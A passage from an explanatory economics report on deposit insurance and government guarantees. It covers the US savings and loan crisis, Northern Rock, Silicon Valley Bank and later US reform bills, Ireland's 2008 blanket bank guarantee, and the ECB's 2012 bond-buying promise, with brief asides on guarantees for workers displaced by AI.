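| Takes another 100 in deposits and gambles it all | 247 | 95 | 23.5 | 52.5 |

Owners with 50 of their own money in the business would refuse the same scheme, because it would leave them with 47.5 on average. Uninsured depositors would refuse to fund it. Insured depositors have no reason to ask what the lender does with their money, so the lender can attract as much money as it likes by offering slightly more interest than its rivals.

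Congress made this easier in 1980 by raising the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. According to Christine Bradley's history of the limit in the agency's *Banking Review* (FDIC 2000), the FDIC's chairman had told Congress that inflation justified about $60,000, but he accepted $100,000 on condition that banks received smaller rebates on their insurance premiums. Congress was about to phase out the caps on deposit interest, and legislators wanted to help savings and loans attract money once they had to compete on rates. One Senate supporter said a higher limit "represents no additional cost to the insurance fund".

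Federal and state laws also let the associations move into riskier business. Their assets grew by 56 percent from 1982 to 1985, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Brokers contributed to this growth by placing large deposits with whichever lender paid the most interest. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in 1984. The FDIC mentions investments in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, but thinks that loans to property developers caused most of the damage.

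Those loans could look profitable until they failed. A developer who asked for $1 million over two years might owe $240,000 in interest and $40,000 in fees. The lender would add both to the loan, making it $1.28 million, and pay itself out of the extra money. It could report a healthy income before the developer had repaid anything, and hide old losses by making new loans.

### Why the regulators waited

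A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent lenders in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration opposed spending public money and did not want to alarm people by closing many lenders at once. Many officials also believed that the losses existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Rates fell in 1983 and many lenders became profitable again, but a tenth of the industry was still insolvent by ordinary accounting.

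Regulators had meanwhile made insolvency harder to see. They cut the capital an association had to hold from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. They also let associations spread losses on mortgage sales over ten years and count the unrecognized part as an asset. Because regulators could act only against lenders that were insolvent under these looser rules, they had to wait while others lost more. The regulator also had too few examiners and paid them about a third less than the Federal Reserve paid its own.

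Curry and Shibut, economists at the FDIC, put the final cost of the savings and loan failures from 1986 to 1995 at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry paid the rest. An earlier government audit had estimated $160 billion. The 1,043 institutions that failed had assets of $519 billion, so the cleanup cost about 29 cents per dollar of assets.

Delay can explain only part of the difference between $25 billion and $153 billion. The lower figure is based on assuming that insolvent lenders owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets were worth. Nearly 500 new associations opened between 1980 and 1986, and a property crash in the Southwest would have hurt many lenders however quickly regulators had acted. But delay gave insolvent lenders years to gamble, and it harmed sound ones too. In Texas, healthy banks had to pay about half a percentage point more interest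 because insolvent lenders were competing with them for deposits.

Insurance alone did not cause the savings and loan disaster. Mutual savings banks, mostly in the Northeast, had the same trouble with interest rates and the same $100,000 insurance limit as savings and loans, but the FDIC insured them, and their failures cost far less. The FDIC says this was because it had the money to close failing banks and the will to restrain the others. The agency is judging its own record, though the difference in cost is large. The national commission that studied the crisis called deposit insurance a necessary condition for the collapse and concluded that the higher limit made it worse.

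Federal deposit insurance did what its designers intended, since insured savers mostly left their money in place while the press reported one failure after another. Depositors did run in 1985 in Ohio and Maryland, where some savings and loans relied on state-sponsored insurance funds.

### More risk in calm years, less in a crisis

*Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, 2002) used data on 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that banking crises were more likely in countries with explicit deposit insurance, especially where governments had freed interest rates and legal institutions were weak. The link was stronger where cover was more generous. This does not prove that insurance caused the crises, because countries with shaky banks may be more inclined to adopt it. The conditions in which the link was strongest are much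 like those in Texas in 1984.

Those data end before the global financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, which let researchers study how deposit insurance affects banks in a crisis. In *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (2014), Deniz Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Min Zhu compared banks in many countries before and during that crisis. Banks in countries with generous insurance took more risk before the crisis, but during it, banks in countries with deposit insurance were safer and their banking systems more stable. Over the whole period the harm outweighed the benefit, though good supervision reduced the harm.

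That overall result depends on how bad the crisis was and how many calm years the sample contains for each year of crisis. The sample covers one crisis and a few years before it, so the result is a weak guide to the balance of harm and benefit over several decades. The pattern within the sample is more useful. The harm from moral hazard appears in the calm years and the benefit of the guarantee appears in the crisis, so judging a guarantee by only one of these periods would be misleading.

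### Northern Rock and the savers who paid attention

Britain had tried to keep savers careful by making them bear part of any loss. In 2007 its insurance scheme covered the first £2,000 of a person's savings in full and 90 percent of the next £33,000. A saver with £30,000 in a failed bank would have lost £2,800.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, got less than a quarter of its funding from deposits and most of the rest from investors. In August 2007 those investors stopped lending. On the evening of September 13 the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency help, and the next morning savers were queuing at its branches.

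Northern Rock's savers had good reason to queue. Someone with £30,000 who saw only a one-in-ten chance of failure stood to lose £280 on average by staying away, while queuing took an afternoon. A saver with more than £35,000 stood to lose everything above that amount. Nobody could be sure how soon the scheme would pay, which had also worried insured savers in Gujarat.

Partial cover was meant to make savers watch their bank, but few savers can judge a mortgage lender's finances. They can only withdraw their money when they hear bad news, and if thousands do so at once, the bank suffers a run. Partial cover therefore gave savers a reason to run but no useful way to prevent trouble earlier.

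On Monday, September 17, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Alistair Darling, promised that the government would guarantee all existing deposits at Northern Rock. The queues soon disappeared. Two weeks later the authorities scrapped the 10 percent loss and covered savings in full up to £35,000. A year after that, Ireland guaranteed almost all the debts of its largest banks.

Full deposit insurance would not have saved Northern Rock. In *Reflections on Northern Rock* (2009), the economist Hyun Song Shin stresses that investors had run a month before savers did, out of public view. Darling's promise ended the queues but did not bring back the investors or restore public confidence. Savers had withdrawn more than half of the bank's retail deposits by the end of 2007, and the government nationalized it in February 2008.

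### Silicon Valley Bank and deposits above the limit

In 2023, American law insured each depositor up to $250,000 per bank. Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, whose accounts were far larger. According to Macey's *Introduction to Yale Journal on Regulation Symposium on Financial Regulation*, 93 percent of its deposits were uninsured.

Silicon Valley Bank had made much the same mistake as the savings and loans. It had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The two amounts together were about four-fifths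 of its deposits. Regulators closed the bank on March 10.

Silicon Valley Bank's losses were real, and its failure cost the insurance fund $16.1 billion. In Goldstein and Pauzner's terms, the bank was weak enough for bad news to set off a run. If the government had insured every deposit, most customers would probably have stayed, and the bank could have kept operating despite its losses, as insolvent savings and loans did in 1982. The run was frightening and destructive, but in two days it closed a bank that might have stayed open for years with all its deposits insured. The bank had assets of about $209 billion, so its failure cost the fund about 8 cents per dollar of assets, compared with 29 cents for the savings and loans. A good part of the difference is due to the bonds it held, which were much safer than loans to property developers.

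On Sunday, March 12, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which had also failed, would have access to all their money the next day. They exceeded the legal insurance limit by using an exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system. Shareholders lost their investment, and other banks would pay for covering uninsured deposits. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend banks the full face value of their bonds, even if the bonds were worth less. The emergency lending of March 1933 worked similarly.

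The government had rescued depositors at two banks without promising to rescue them at a third. When a senator asked Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen that March whether every community bank would get the same treatment, she replied that it would depend on whether officials judged a bank's failure to be a danger to the system. The rescue did not completely stop the withdrawals. First Republic Bank in San Francisco depended on uninsured customers for 68 percent of its deposits. They kept leaving, and the bank failed on May 1, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $15.6 billion.

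### Why a government breaks its own limit

When a government limits deposit insurance, it promises to pay up to the limit and implies that it will not pay above it. People usually doubt the first promise because they fear that the government can't afford to keep it. They doubt the second because, when a large bank fails, covering the uninsured deposits is cheaper than letting those depositors lose their money.

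Suppose covering the losses of uninsured depositors at a failed bank would cost the government 10, and refusing would set off runs at other banks that cost the country 50. The government will pay, even if it promised not to. If the failed bank is small and refusing would do only 2 in damage, the government can refuse. Depositors who work this out will see that uninsured money is safer in a large bank and move it there when they get nervous.

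McCarville Report's *Lucas Calls for Targeted Deposit Insurance Reform* describes a complaint by Frank Lucas, a congressman from Oklahoma, that depositors at several large banks were rescued in 2023 but those at a small Oklahoma bank did not get the same protection when it failed. That bank, in the town of Lindsay, closed in October 2024, and customers at first got back only half of their money above the insurance limit.

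Losses like those in Lindsay have become unusual. The legal scholar Michael Ohlrogge, in *Why Have Uninsured Depositors Become De Facto Insured?*, found that uninsured depositors lost money in only 6 percent of American bank failures from 2008 to 2022, although such losses had been common from 1992 to 2007. The FDIC usually spares them quietly, by selling the failed bank to a healthy one that takes on all the deposits. But the remaining risk is enough to make a careful treasurer withdraw at the first rumor, since moving the money costs almost nothing. A government that usually rescues uninsured depositors but won't promise to do so in advance therefore bears much of the cost of full insurance without preventing runs.

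The usual argument for rescuing uninsured depositors is that firms would otherwise miss payrolls and lay off workers. That danger is probably slight when a small bank fails, but it would have been much greater if every company with deposits at Silicon Valley Bank had lost access to its money at once.

### The American argument over a higher limit

If governments rescue large depositors anyway, they could insure them openly and charge for it. Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks first proposed insuring up to $20 million in each business account that pays no interest, the kind firms use for payrolls and bills. They later cut the limit to $10 million. Their latest version, the *Main Street Depositor Protection Act*, introduced on March 25, 2026, would let regulators choose a limit of up to $5 million. A Senate aide quoted in Semafor's *Lawmakers introduce revamped bipartisan deposit insurance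 bill* said critics had thought the earlier cap too high and not based on data.

Shaffer, Ryan and Wolff argue for higher deposit insurance coverage in *Deposit insurance should prevent bank runs, not just react to them*. All three run regional banks, which would gain from it. They argue that deposits moved to the largest banks before the 2023 rescue because a finance officer who has to pay staff on Friday cannot wait to find out whether regulators will step in. Businesses therefore need to know beforehand that their money is safe. Their argument follows the logic of Diamond and Dybvig's model.

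A limit of $5 million might not have stopped this run. The ten largest accounts at Silicon Valley Bank held a total of $13.3 billion, according to testimony by the FDIC's chairman at the time. Owners of such accounts would still have had strong reason to withdraw their money, and smaller customers would have had to trust the new guarantee while the largest ones withdrew.

Much of the opposition is about who would pay. The largest banks would pay higher premiums but get no extra cover, and their spokeswoman told Semafor (*big banks dig in against deposit insurance changes*) that the idea was "a solution in search of a problem". Under the bill, banks with assets of $10 billion or less would pay nothing extra for ten years, according to the community bank lobby group ICBA (2026). The FDIC warns in American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* that wider cover would leave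 its fund smaller relative to insured deposits, so it might have to charge banks more.

The House of Representatives has considered other plans, including one to revive a program from the 2008 crisis that could insure such business accounts without limit. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) also lists bills to change how the limit rises with inflation and to order a study of higher limits.

In spring 2026 the Hagerty and Alsobrooks bill was before committees in both chambers. A more modest change became law that summer. Ludwig (2026), in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks*, welcomes its provisions on reciprocal deposits, in which banks divide a large deposit among themselves so that each piece stays under the insurance limit. Ludwig co-founded a network that arranges these swaps. A company that uses such a network can already insure many millions of dollars, so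 the $250,000 limit mostly restricts customers who have not made the effort to use one.

A new consortium of community banks also plans to offer private insurance on deposits above the limit. Skeptics point to the spotty record of such schemes (Wack 2026, *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*). A single slump could hit many similar small banks at once, as one did the members of the state insurance funds in the 1920s.

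The federal deposit insurance fund has been healthy enough for the FDIC to propose lower premiums, Sanneh reported in June (2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). Five months later, regulators closed United Fidelity Bank in Indiana, the largest American bank failure since 2024 (Jackson, 2026, *First Citizens Bank Takes Over United Fidelity*). The failure is expected to cost the fund $1.83 billion, and First Citizens took on most of the deposits (Williams, 2026, *FDIC takes over failed United Fidelity Bank*).

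### Remedies for the bank and remedies for the depositor

Every way of containing moral hazard puts pressure on the bank, which chooses the risks, or on depositors, whom the guarantee is supposed to calm.

| Remedy | Who feels it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the amount insured | Depositor | Large depositors ran from Silicon Valley Bank, and the government then paid them in full |
| Cover for only part of each deposit | Depositor | Savers queued at Northern Rock, and Britain dropped the rule two weeks after the run |
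| Premiums that rise with risk | Bank | In 2000 the weakest American banks paid 27 cents a year per $100 of deposits, and the healthiest nothing |
| Supervision | Bank | Weak at the savings and loans, stricter at the mutual savings banks |
| Closing a bank before its own money runs out | Bank | Officials left insolvent savings and loans open for years |
| Losses for owners and managers | Bank | Shareholders of Silicon Valley Bank lost their investment |

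Remedies aimed at depositors weaken the guarantee, because they work only if depositors fear losing money. Remedies aimed at the bank avoid this problem, since a bank can pay a high premium or lose its license without giving its depositors reason to worry.

Premiums alone are unlikely to be enough. In the example of the insolvent lender, gambling cost the insurer 27.5 per 100 of deposits on average, about a hundred times the top premium rate in 2000. Charging that much would close the lender, and the insurer would first have to know that the lender was gambling. Macey would rely more on the people who own and run banks, and points out that between the Civil War and the Depression the shareholders of a failed bank often had to pay in more money to meet depositors' claims.

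Closing banks early does the most to limit the insurer's losses, because a bank that closes while it still has some money of its own costs the insurer little or nothing. After the savings and loan disaster, a 1991 law required American supervisors to step in as a bank's capital fell. But the law relies on reported capital, and Silicon Valley Bank's looked adequate because accounting rules let it leave out most of the fall in the value of its bonds. The law therefore did not force supervisors to act before depositors withdrew their money.

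A promise to people who lose work to AI would divide these roles differently, though this is an inference, since no source here covers the comparison. Employers decide on most layoffs, so charging them could discourage layoffs without frightening workers, much as an insurance premium can discourage a bank from taking risks. But workers also make choices that affect the cost, such as whether to retrain or how soon to take another job, and any pressure on those choices would make the guarantee a little less reassuring.

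## Ireland's guarantee of its banks in 2008

On September 30, 2008, Ireland guaranteed nearly everything that six banks owed, to bondholders as well as depositors. Britain's earlier promise to Northern Rock's savers had covered only one bank's deposits. Money began flowing back into the Irish banks at once. Two years later the government could hardly borrow, its banks faced another run, and it needed emergency loans from the European Union and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

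### One night in Dublin

Irish banks had funded a property boom by borrowing abroad. Their net foreign borrowing rose from 19 percent of national income in late 2003 to 64 percent in early 2007, according to *Distinctive Features of the Irish Banking Crisis* (2023) by Patrick Honohan, who became governor of Ireland's central bank the year after the guarantee. Property prices peaked in early 2007, and foreign lenders began to pull back. By late September 2008, two weeks after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, Anglo Irish Bank was running out of cash. Anglo was the country's third-largest bank and one of its most aggressive lenders to property developers.

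Nobody took official minutes on the night of the guarantee. The Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *The Guarantee* (2016), a chapter of the Irish parliament's report on the crisis, reconstructs the night from the evidence of more than 20 witnesses. Ministers and officials met on the evening of Monday, September 29. The regulators told them that all six banks were solvent but short of cash. The heads of the two largest, AIB and Bank of Ireland, arrived at about 9:30 and warned that within weeks they would be relying on overnight loans. During the evening, news came that the US Congress had voted down a bank rescue. The prime minister, Brian Cowen, talked alone with the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, and they came back in favor of a guarantee. Officials telephoned the rest of the cabinet for approval between about 1:20 and 1:50 in the morning.

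The guarantee ran for two years and covered all deposits, including those of companies and other banks, and most of the banks' bonds. It even covered dated subordinated debt, bonds that pay more interest because their holders lose money before ordinary creditors do. The central bank's draft, written earlier that evening, covered only deposits and loans between banks, for six months. The debts covered by the guarantee are usually put at €440 billion, more than twice what Ireland produced in a year. Republican News' *Noonan accused in nine billion* (2016), an article on a partisan news site, repeats the €440 billion figure.

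Investors immediately saw the banks as less risky. *A Pyrrhic Victory?* (Acharya, Drechsler and Schnabl, 2014) reports that the price of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default, fell overnight from about €4 to €1.50 a year per €100 of Irish bank debt. New deposits also started to arrive, although the government had so far issued only a press statement. Parliament passed the law on October 2, and the banks formally joined the scheme at the end of the month. Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official, told the inquiry that by then there was no going back, because the promise had brought in billions.

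### Short of cash or insolvent

If the banks had only been short of cash, the guarantee might have cost almost nothing, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model. Some people at the meeting doubted that cash was the only problem. AIB's chairman, Dermot Gleeson, later said "we didn't think some of them were solvent". The government's draft statement called the banks solvent, and the bankers had the word removed.

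The banks' losses turned out to be very large. Honohan writes that a realistic allowance for expected losses would have wiped out the capital of at least some of the banks. AIB's accounts for 2008 set aside €2.3 billion for bad loans, and by 2012 the figure was about eight times that. The agency that the state set up to buy the banks' property loans paid €31.8 billion for loans on which borrowers owed €74.4 billion.

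Cardiff had pointed out during the night that once the state had guaranteed a bank's debts, it could not let the bank fail and would have to cover any shortfall. Between March 2009 and the end of 2010 the state put €46.8 billion into the banks, and it later added another €20 billion. The Comptroller and Auditor General, the state's auditor, puts the net cost up to the end of 2021 at €45.7 billion in *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures*. Anglo and Irish Nationwide, a smaller property lender, account for €37.3 billion. That figure leaves out the profits of the loan-buying agency, which the auditor could not divide among the banks.

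Other tallies look better because they omit some costs. RTÉ's *How much did the bank bailout cost taxpayers?* (2025) excludes interest on the money the state borrowed. The Government of Ireland's *Tánaiste welcomes the €1.6 billion recommended cash offer for Permanent TSB*, which announced the sale of the state's last bank shares, also leaves out Anglo and Irish Nationwide. The Journal's *Never mind the spin* had already called an earlier version of that tally misleading, because those two banks received €34.5 billion, of which the state will never recover €33.4 billion.

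| Tally | What it counts | Result for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Comptroller and Auditor General | All the banks to the end of 2021, including interest | Loss of €45.7 billion |
| RTÉ | All the banks to June 2025, without interest | Loss of about €32 billion |
| Government of Ireland | The three surviving banks, without interest | Gain of about €1.3 billion |

Counting only fees and claims, the guarantees made a profit. The banks paid €4.5 billion in fees, while creditors claimed only about €1.1 billion. The Irish Times' *State paid out €934m to IBRC bondholders on liquidation* explains that these claims came in 2013, under a successor scheme, when the state liquidated what was left of Anglo and Irish Nationwide. Almost all the cost came from the capital the state gave the banks so that they could keep paying their creditors themselves. A low level of claims is therefore weak evidence that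 a guarantee was cheap, whether in Ireland or in the United States in 1934.

The Irish government entered the crisis with a top credit rating and a public debt of about a quarter of annual output. By 2011 the debt was larger than annual output. The bank rescue accounts for only part of the rise, because the property crash also cut tax revenue and unemployment reached 16 percent. Investors began to refuse to lend to the government in September 2010, the month the original guarantee expired. In November, as its borrowing costs rose and all the main banks faced runs, the government agreed to an EU-IMF loan program that required further spending cuts and tax rises.

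By then the government wanted some of the banks' senior bondholders to share the losses. According to The Journal, the parliamentary inquiry found that the European Central Bank (ECB) threatened to withdraw emergency lending from Irish banks if the government went ahead.

### How the banks' risk became the state's

In the month after the guarantee, the price of insuring the Irish government's debt more than quadrupled, to over €1 a year per €100 of debt. Within six months it was €4, the same as the price of insuring the banks' debt before the guarantee. Acharya and colleagues argue that a rescue moves risk from the banks to the state, and that some of that risk then returns to the banks.

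In their model, the government pays for a rescue out of future taxes. Higher taxes discourage firms from investing, so beyond some point a higher rate brings in less money. A government that already owes a lot reaches that point sooner. It may then do better to borrow without raising taxes to match, and accept some risk of default. Its existing bonds lose value, which hurts the banks because they own many of those bonds and because the guarantee on their debts now comes from a weaker state. Any further bad news about the economy makes both the government and the banks look riskier.

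Acharya and colleagues tested this using the daily prices of default insurance on 36 European banks and their governments from January 2007 to April 2011. Before the rescues, the price of insurance rose steeply for banks but barely moved for governments. The relationship between the two prices then changed twice.

| Period | Change in the price for banks when the price for their government rose 10 percent |
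|---|---|
| Before the rescues, to September 25, 2008 | None that the data could detect |
| During the rescues, to October 21, 2008 | Fell 5.8 percent |
| After the rescues, to April 2011 | Rose 0.9 percent |

Bad economic news could push up both prices without any loop between them. Acharya and colleagues tested for this using the fact that a guarantee protects a bank's lenders but not its shareholders. News about the economy should affect the bank's shares, while doubts about the guarantee should mostly affect its debt. When they allowed for movements in each bank's share price, the link between banks and governments remained almost as strong.

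By these estimates, however, a doubling of the government's price would raise the banks' price by only about 6 percent, or 11 percent on weekly data, which seems too little to start a run. The method probably understates the loop's strength, since it removes anything that affected all the banks on the same day. The data also can't fully separate the effect of the weaker guarantee from the effect of the banks' losses on government bonds. A household guarantee would mostly lack the second effect, because few workers keep much of their savings in government bonds.

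The link was stronger in countries with more public debt and in the euro area, where governments could not create their own money and the ECB did not promise to buy their bonds until 2012.

Iceland's refusal to guarantee its banks' foreign debts protected the state's credit but did not spare its people a deep recession. Its three largest banks owed foreigners far more than the country produced in a year. The government started to rescue the first bank, saw that it could not save them all, and left the foreign creditors with their losses. The price of insuring the government's debt, which had gone above €10 per €100, fell well below Ireland's by early 2011. But Iceland's output shrank by more than Ireland's, its currency collapsed and inflation soared.

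### Whether Ireland was typical

Many governments had made similar promises. Two IMF economists, Laeven and Valencia (2008), compared 42 banking crises in *The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises*. The government announced a blanket guarantee in 14 of them. The paper came out in October 2008, too early to include Ireland in the tests. They measured panic by how much the central bank had to lend to the banks.

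On average, this lending slowed after a guarantee. It fell in Sweden, Finland, Mexico and Malaysia, for example, and leveled off in Thailand, but it kept rising in Indonesia, Japan and Ecuador. Ecuador had undermined its guarantee by introducing a tax on every bank transaction at the same time, which gave people a new reason to withdraw their money.

Foreign creditors kept withdrawing their money whether or not there was a guarantee. Laeven and Valencia suggest that foreigners can easily invest elsewhere, so they lose little by leaving but could lose a great deal if they stay and the guarantee fails. The published version of their paper, *The use of blanket guarantees in banking crises*, attributes the withdrawals to doubts about whether the government could and would pay. This suggests that Ireland was badly placed, because its banks relied heavily on foreign money.

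Countries that gave guarantees also spent more on cleaning up their banks, but governments tend to use guarantees in the worst crises, which would be expensive anyway. Laeven and Valencia found that guarantees added substantially to the cost only when central banks were also lending heavily. Ireland ended up with both, and at one point all six banks were using emergency loans from the central bank. Clear plans for restructuring banks reduced the need for central bank lending more than guarantees did. Ireland guaranteed its banks first and worked out their losses over the next two and a half years.

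Ireland's guarantee was also unusually wide because it covered subordinated debt, which most earlier guarantees left out. Honohan's official 2010 report on the crisis called its scope "exceptionally broad", as The Irish Times' *Guarantee narrowed resolution options* records, and concluded that this had raised the potential cost and left fewer ways of dealing with failed banks.

### The officials' defense

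John Hurley, the central bank governor in 2008, told the inquiry that Anglo's failure would have started runs on the other banks. He had advised that a collapse would set the country back 25 years and that the government would get only one attempt to restore confidence. Hurley reported that Jean-Claude Trichet, the ECB's president, had told him that no common European plan was coming and that no bank should fail. Trichet told the inquiry that the ECB learned of the guarantee from the media.

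The claim that there was no time is weaker. The inquiry found that the central bank had arranged enough emergency lending for every bank to open the next morning. Officials had formally noted the idea of a guarantee in January, February and June. In February the finance department had warned that an open-ended guarantee would expose public funds and should not be "part of the tool kit", according to The Irish Times' *Banking inquiry report*. Hurley answered that emergency loans to Anglo could not have stayed secret, and that news of them would have spread the panic.

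Cardiff, the state's debt agency and its advisers at the investment bank Merrill Lynch favored nationalizing Anglo. Cowen thought nationalization would make the state responsible for Anglo's debts indefinitely, while a guarantee would expire. But the state nationalized Anglo within four months, so the time limit gave it little protection.

Nationalization might not have saved much money. Merrill Lynch's plan would also have used a state guarantee to protect depositors, senior creditors and holders of dated subordinated debt at Anglo and Irish Nationwide. Shareholders and the most junior creditors would have absorbed up to €8.9 billion of losses, but the shareholders of the rescued banks lost nearly everything anyway. Honohan criticizes the guarantee as blanket and unconditional, yet thinks that other choices in September 2008 would probably not have helped much. In this view, the costly mistake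 was letting the lending boom continue from 2004 to 2007.

The inquiry found that ministers had inadequate information about the banks, which is harder to excuse. The loans were already bad before the guarantee, so it did not create most of the losses. But it committed the state to covering those losses, at all six banks at once, before anyone had measured them.

### Paying in a crash

A government can look able to afford a guarantee and still fail to pay when people need the money. Suppose two governments guarantee their banks' debts, and a property crash would cost each country's banks 40.

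| | Could raise in a normal year | Could raise in a property crash | Can cover the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government with many sources of tax | 50 | 45 | Yes |
| Government that relies on taxing property and building | 80 | 30 | No |

In a normal year the second government looks like the safer guarantor. Ireland resembled it in 2007, when its public debt was low and construction directly employed 13 percent of workers. The crash then ruined both the banks' loans and the government's revenue at once. The harshest test the central bank had run, in 2006, was far too mild. It assumed that output would fall by 5 percent over three years and house prices by 21 percent.

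Ireland's case suggests that a promise to workers who lose their jobs to AI would face a similar problem in a country that relies on taxing wages, because the layoffs that led people to claim would also shrink the revenue to pay them. Whether the government could keep its promise would depend on how much it could raise when people claim, not how much it can raise when it makes the promise.

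## The European Central Bank's promise to buy government bonds in 2012

Ireland's government had guaranteed debts in euros, which it could not create. The European Central Bank (ECB) can create them, and in the summer of 2012 it promised to buy the bonds of euro countries in trouble. Spanish and Italian borrowing costs fell steeply, and the ECB has never bought a bond under that promise. Few real guarantees have come so close to the one in Diamond and Dybvig's model, which prevents runs without being used. Economists disagree, however, about how much of the crisis was panic.

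### How fear of default can cause a default

Governments usually repay old bonds by selling new ones, so they depend on lenders' confidence much as banks depend on depositors'. Calvo (1988), in *Servicing the Public Debt*, showed that the same debt can lead to different outcomes depending on what lenders expect. Lenders who fear default demand a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

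Suppose a government owes 100, all due in a year. There is a 3.7 percent chance of a bad year, in which it would default if it owed more than 105. Lenders get nothing in a default, and a safe investment pays 3 percent.

| Rate lenders ask | Due in a year | In a bad year the government |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 103 | pays |
| 7 percent | 107 | defaults |

Both rates are reasonable. A lender at 3 percent always gets 103, while a lender at 7 percent has a 96.3 percent chance of getting 107 and otherwise gets nothing, which also averages 103.

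In *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises with Long Stagnations* (2023), Ayres, Navarro and colleagues work out when both outcomes are possible. In the example, a government that owes less than about 98 could pay even the 7 percent rate in a bad year, so lenders have no reason to ask for it. One that owes more than about 102 would default in a bad year even at 3 percent. Expectations determine the outcome only between those figures. If the chance of a bad year were 20 percent, the range would run from about 82 to 102, and frightened lenders would ask for a rate of about 29 percent. In the paper's full model, expectations can set off a crisis only during a long stagnation.

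The economists Harold Cole and Timothy Kehoe describe a faster kind of crisis, in which lenders refuse to lend at all. *A Self-Fulfilling Model of Mexico's 1994-95 Debt Crisis* (Kehoe and Cole, 1996) defines a "crisis zone", a range of debt in which a government prefers to repay if it can sell new bonds and to default if it cannot. In this zone, a lender who expects the others not to lend should not lend either, as in a bank run. *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises* (Cole and Kehoe, 2000) finds that governments can shrink the zone by borrowing for longer periods, so that less debt falls due at once.

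Long-term borrowing also slows the kind of crisis that Calvo described, because only new bonds carry the new rate. A government that refinances a seventh of its debt each year would pay 7 percent on all of it only after rates had stayed at that level for seven years.

### Why euro countries were exposed

Britain borrows in pounds, which its central bank can create, so its lenders do not have to fear that the government will run out of money to repay them. They may fear inflation instead, which Calvo treats as another form of default. Spain and Italy owed euros, and neither government could order the ECB to create any.

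The economist Paul De Grauwe argued that this makes members of a currency union vulnerable to panic. Saka, Fuertes and Kalotychou (2014) summarize his argument that investors trying to avoid losses from a default can trigger it. Investors also worried that Spain or Italy might leave the euro and repay them in a weaker currency.

For a decade, the two countries had paid almost the same interest rates as Germany. By the summer of 2012 they were paying over 5 percentage points more, according to Ayres and colleagues.

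### The speech and the terms

On July 26, 2012, the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, told investors in London that, "within our mandate", the bank was "ready to do whatever it takes to preserve the euro" (*Verbatim of the remarks made by Mario Draghi*, 2012). He argued that the ECB could act against the part of a country's borrowing costs that did not reflect the country's own weaknesses, because such costs kept the ECB's interest-rate policy from working across the euro area. The yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, which is the return investors demand for holding them, had recently reached a record 7.6 percent and fell to 7 percent after the speech, BBC News reported.

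The bank announced its programme, Outright Monetary Transactions, on August 2 and set out the terms on September 6 in *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (ECB, 2012):

- A country first had to accept a reform programme from the euro area's rescue fund and keep to it.
- The ECB would buy from investors, not directly from governments, and mostly bonds with one to three years to run.
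- It set no limit in advance on how much it would buy.
- It would accept the same treatment as other creditors in a default.
- It would withdraw as much money from the banking system as its purchases put in.

Equal treatment of the ECB and other creditors mattered because, if the ECB had been paid first, each purchase would have made the remaining bonds riskier and given investors another reason to sell. Suppose a country owes 100, of which the ECB holds 40, and can pay only 60. If the ECB took its 40 first, the other creditors would share 20 and get back a third of their money. With equal treatment, they would get back 60 percent.

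Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor, said in December 2025 that the programme was "never ever used" (European Parliament, *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde*, 2025). The ECB's *Annual Accounts 2025*, published in 2026, do not include it among the five programmes under which the bank still holds securities.

The ECB's 2012 promise replaced its Securities Markets Programme, through which it had bought more than €200 billion of government bonds since 2010. The ECB had described that programme as temporary and limited, and Spanish and Italian yields rose to crisis levels despite the purchases. The unlimited promise seems to have calmed investors more than the limited purchases did.

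### How much the promise achieved

Carlo Altavilla, Domenico Giannone and Michele Lenza measured how bond prices moved around the ECB's three announcements. They estimate that the announcements cut Spanish and Italian two-year yields by about 2 percentage points and left German and French yields unchanged. In their model of the four economies, this fall in yields raised output, lending and prices in Spain and Italy.

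Ayres and colleagues report that the extra interest fell further over a longer period, to below 2 percentage points in most of the stressed countries, though other things also changed over that time. From 2015 the ECB bought government bonds on a large scale under a different programme, meant to raise inflation, so low yields after that are poor evidence of the unused promise's effect.

A fall in yields does not prove that the earlier rise was a panic, because investors would also accept lower rates if they expected the ECB to take over real losses. *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases* (Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2018) split the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields into parts by comparing different kinds of bonds and default insurance. Lower default risk accounts for 37 percent of the fall. Reduced fear of a country leaving the euro, which Draghi had used to justify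 acting, accounts for only 13 percent. The other 50 percent came from easing "market segmentation", a shortage of willing investors that pushes the price of a country's bonds lower than the risk justifies. These figures cover the ECB's earlier purchases as well as the 2012 promise.

According to Ayres and colleagues, Luigi Bocola and Alessandro Dovis directly challenge the panic explanation. A government that fears a run should borrow for longer periods, but during the crisis governments borrowed for shorter ones. They infer that the risk of a run was small. Their test concerns lenders refusing to lend, as in Cole and Kehoe's model, so it is weaker evidence against Calvo's spiral of rising interest rates.

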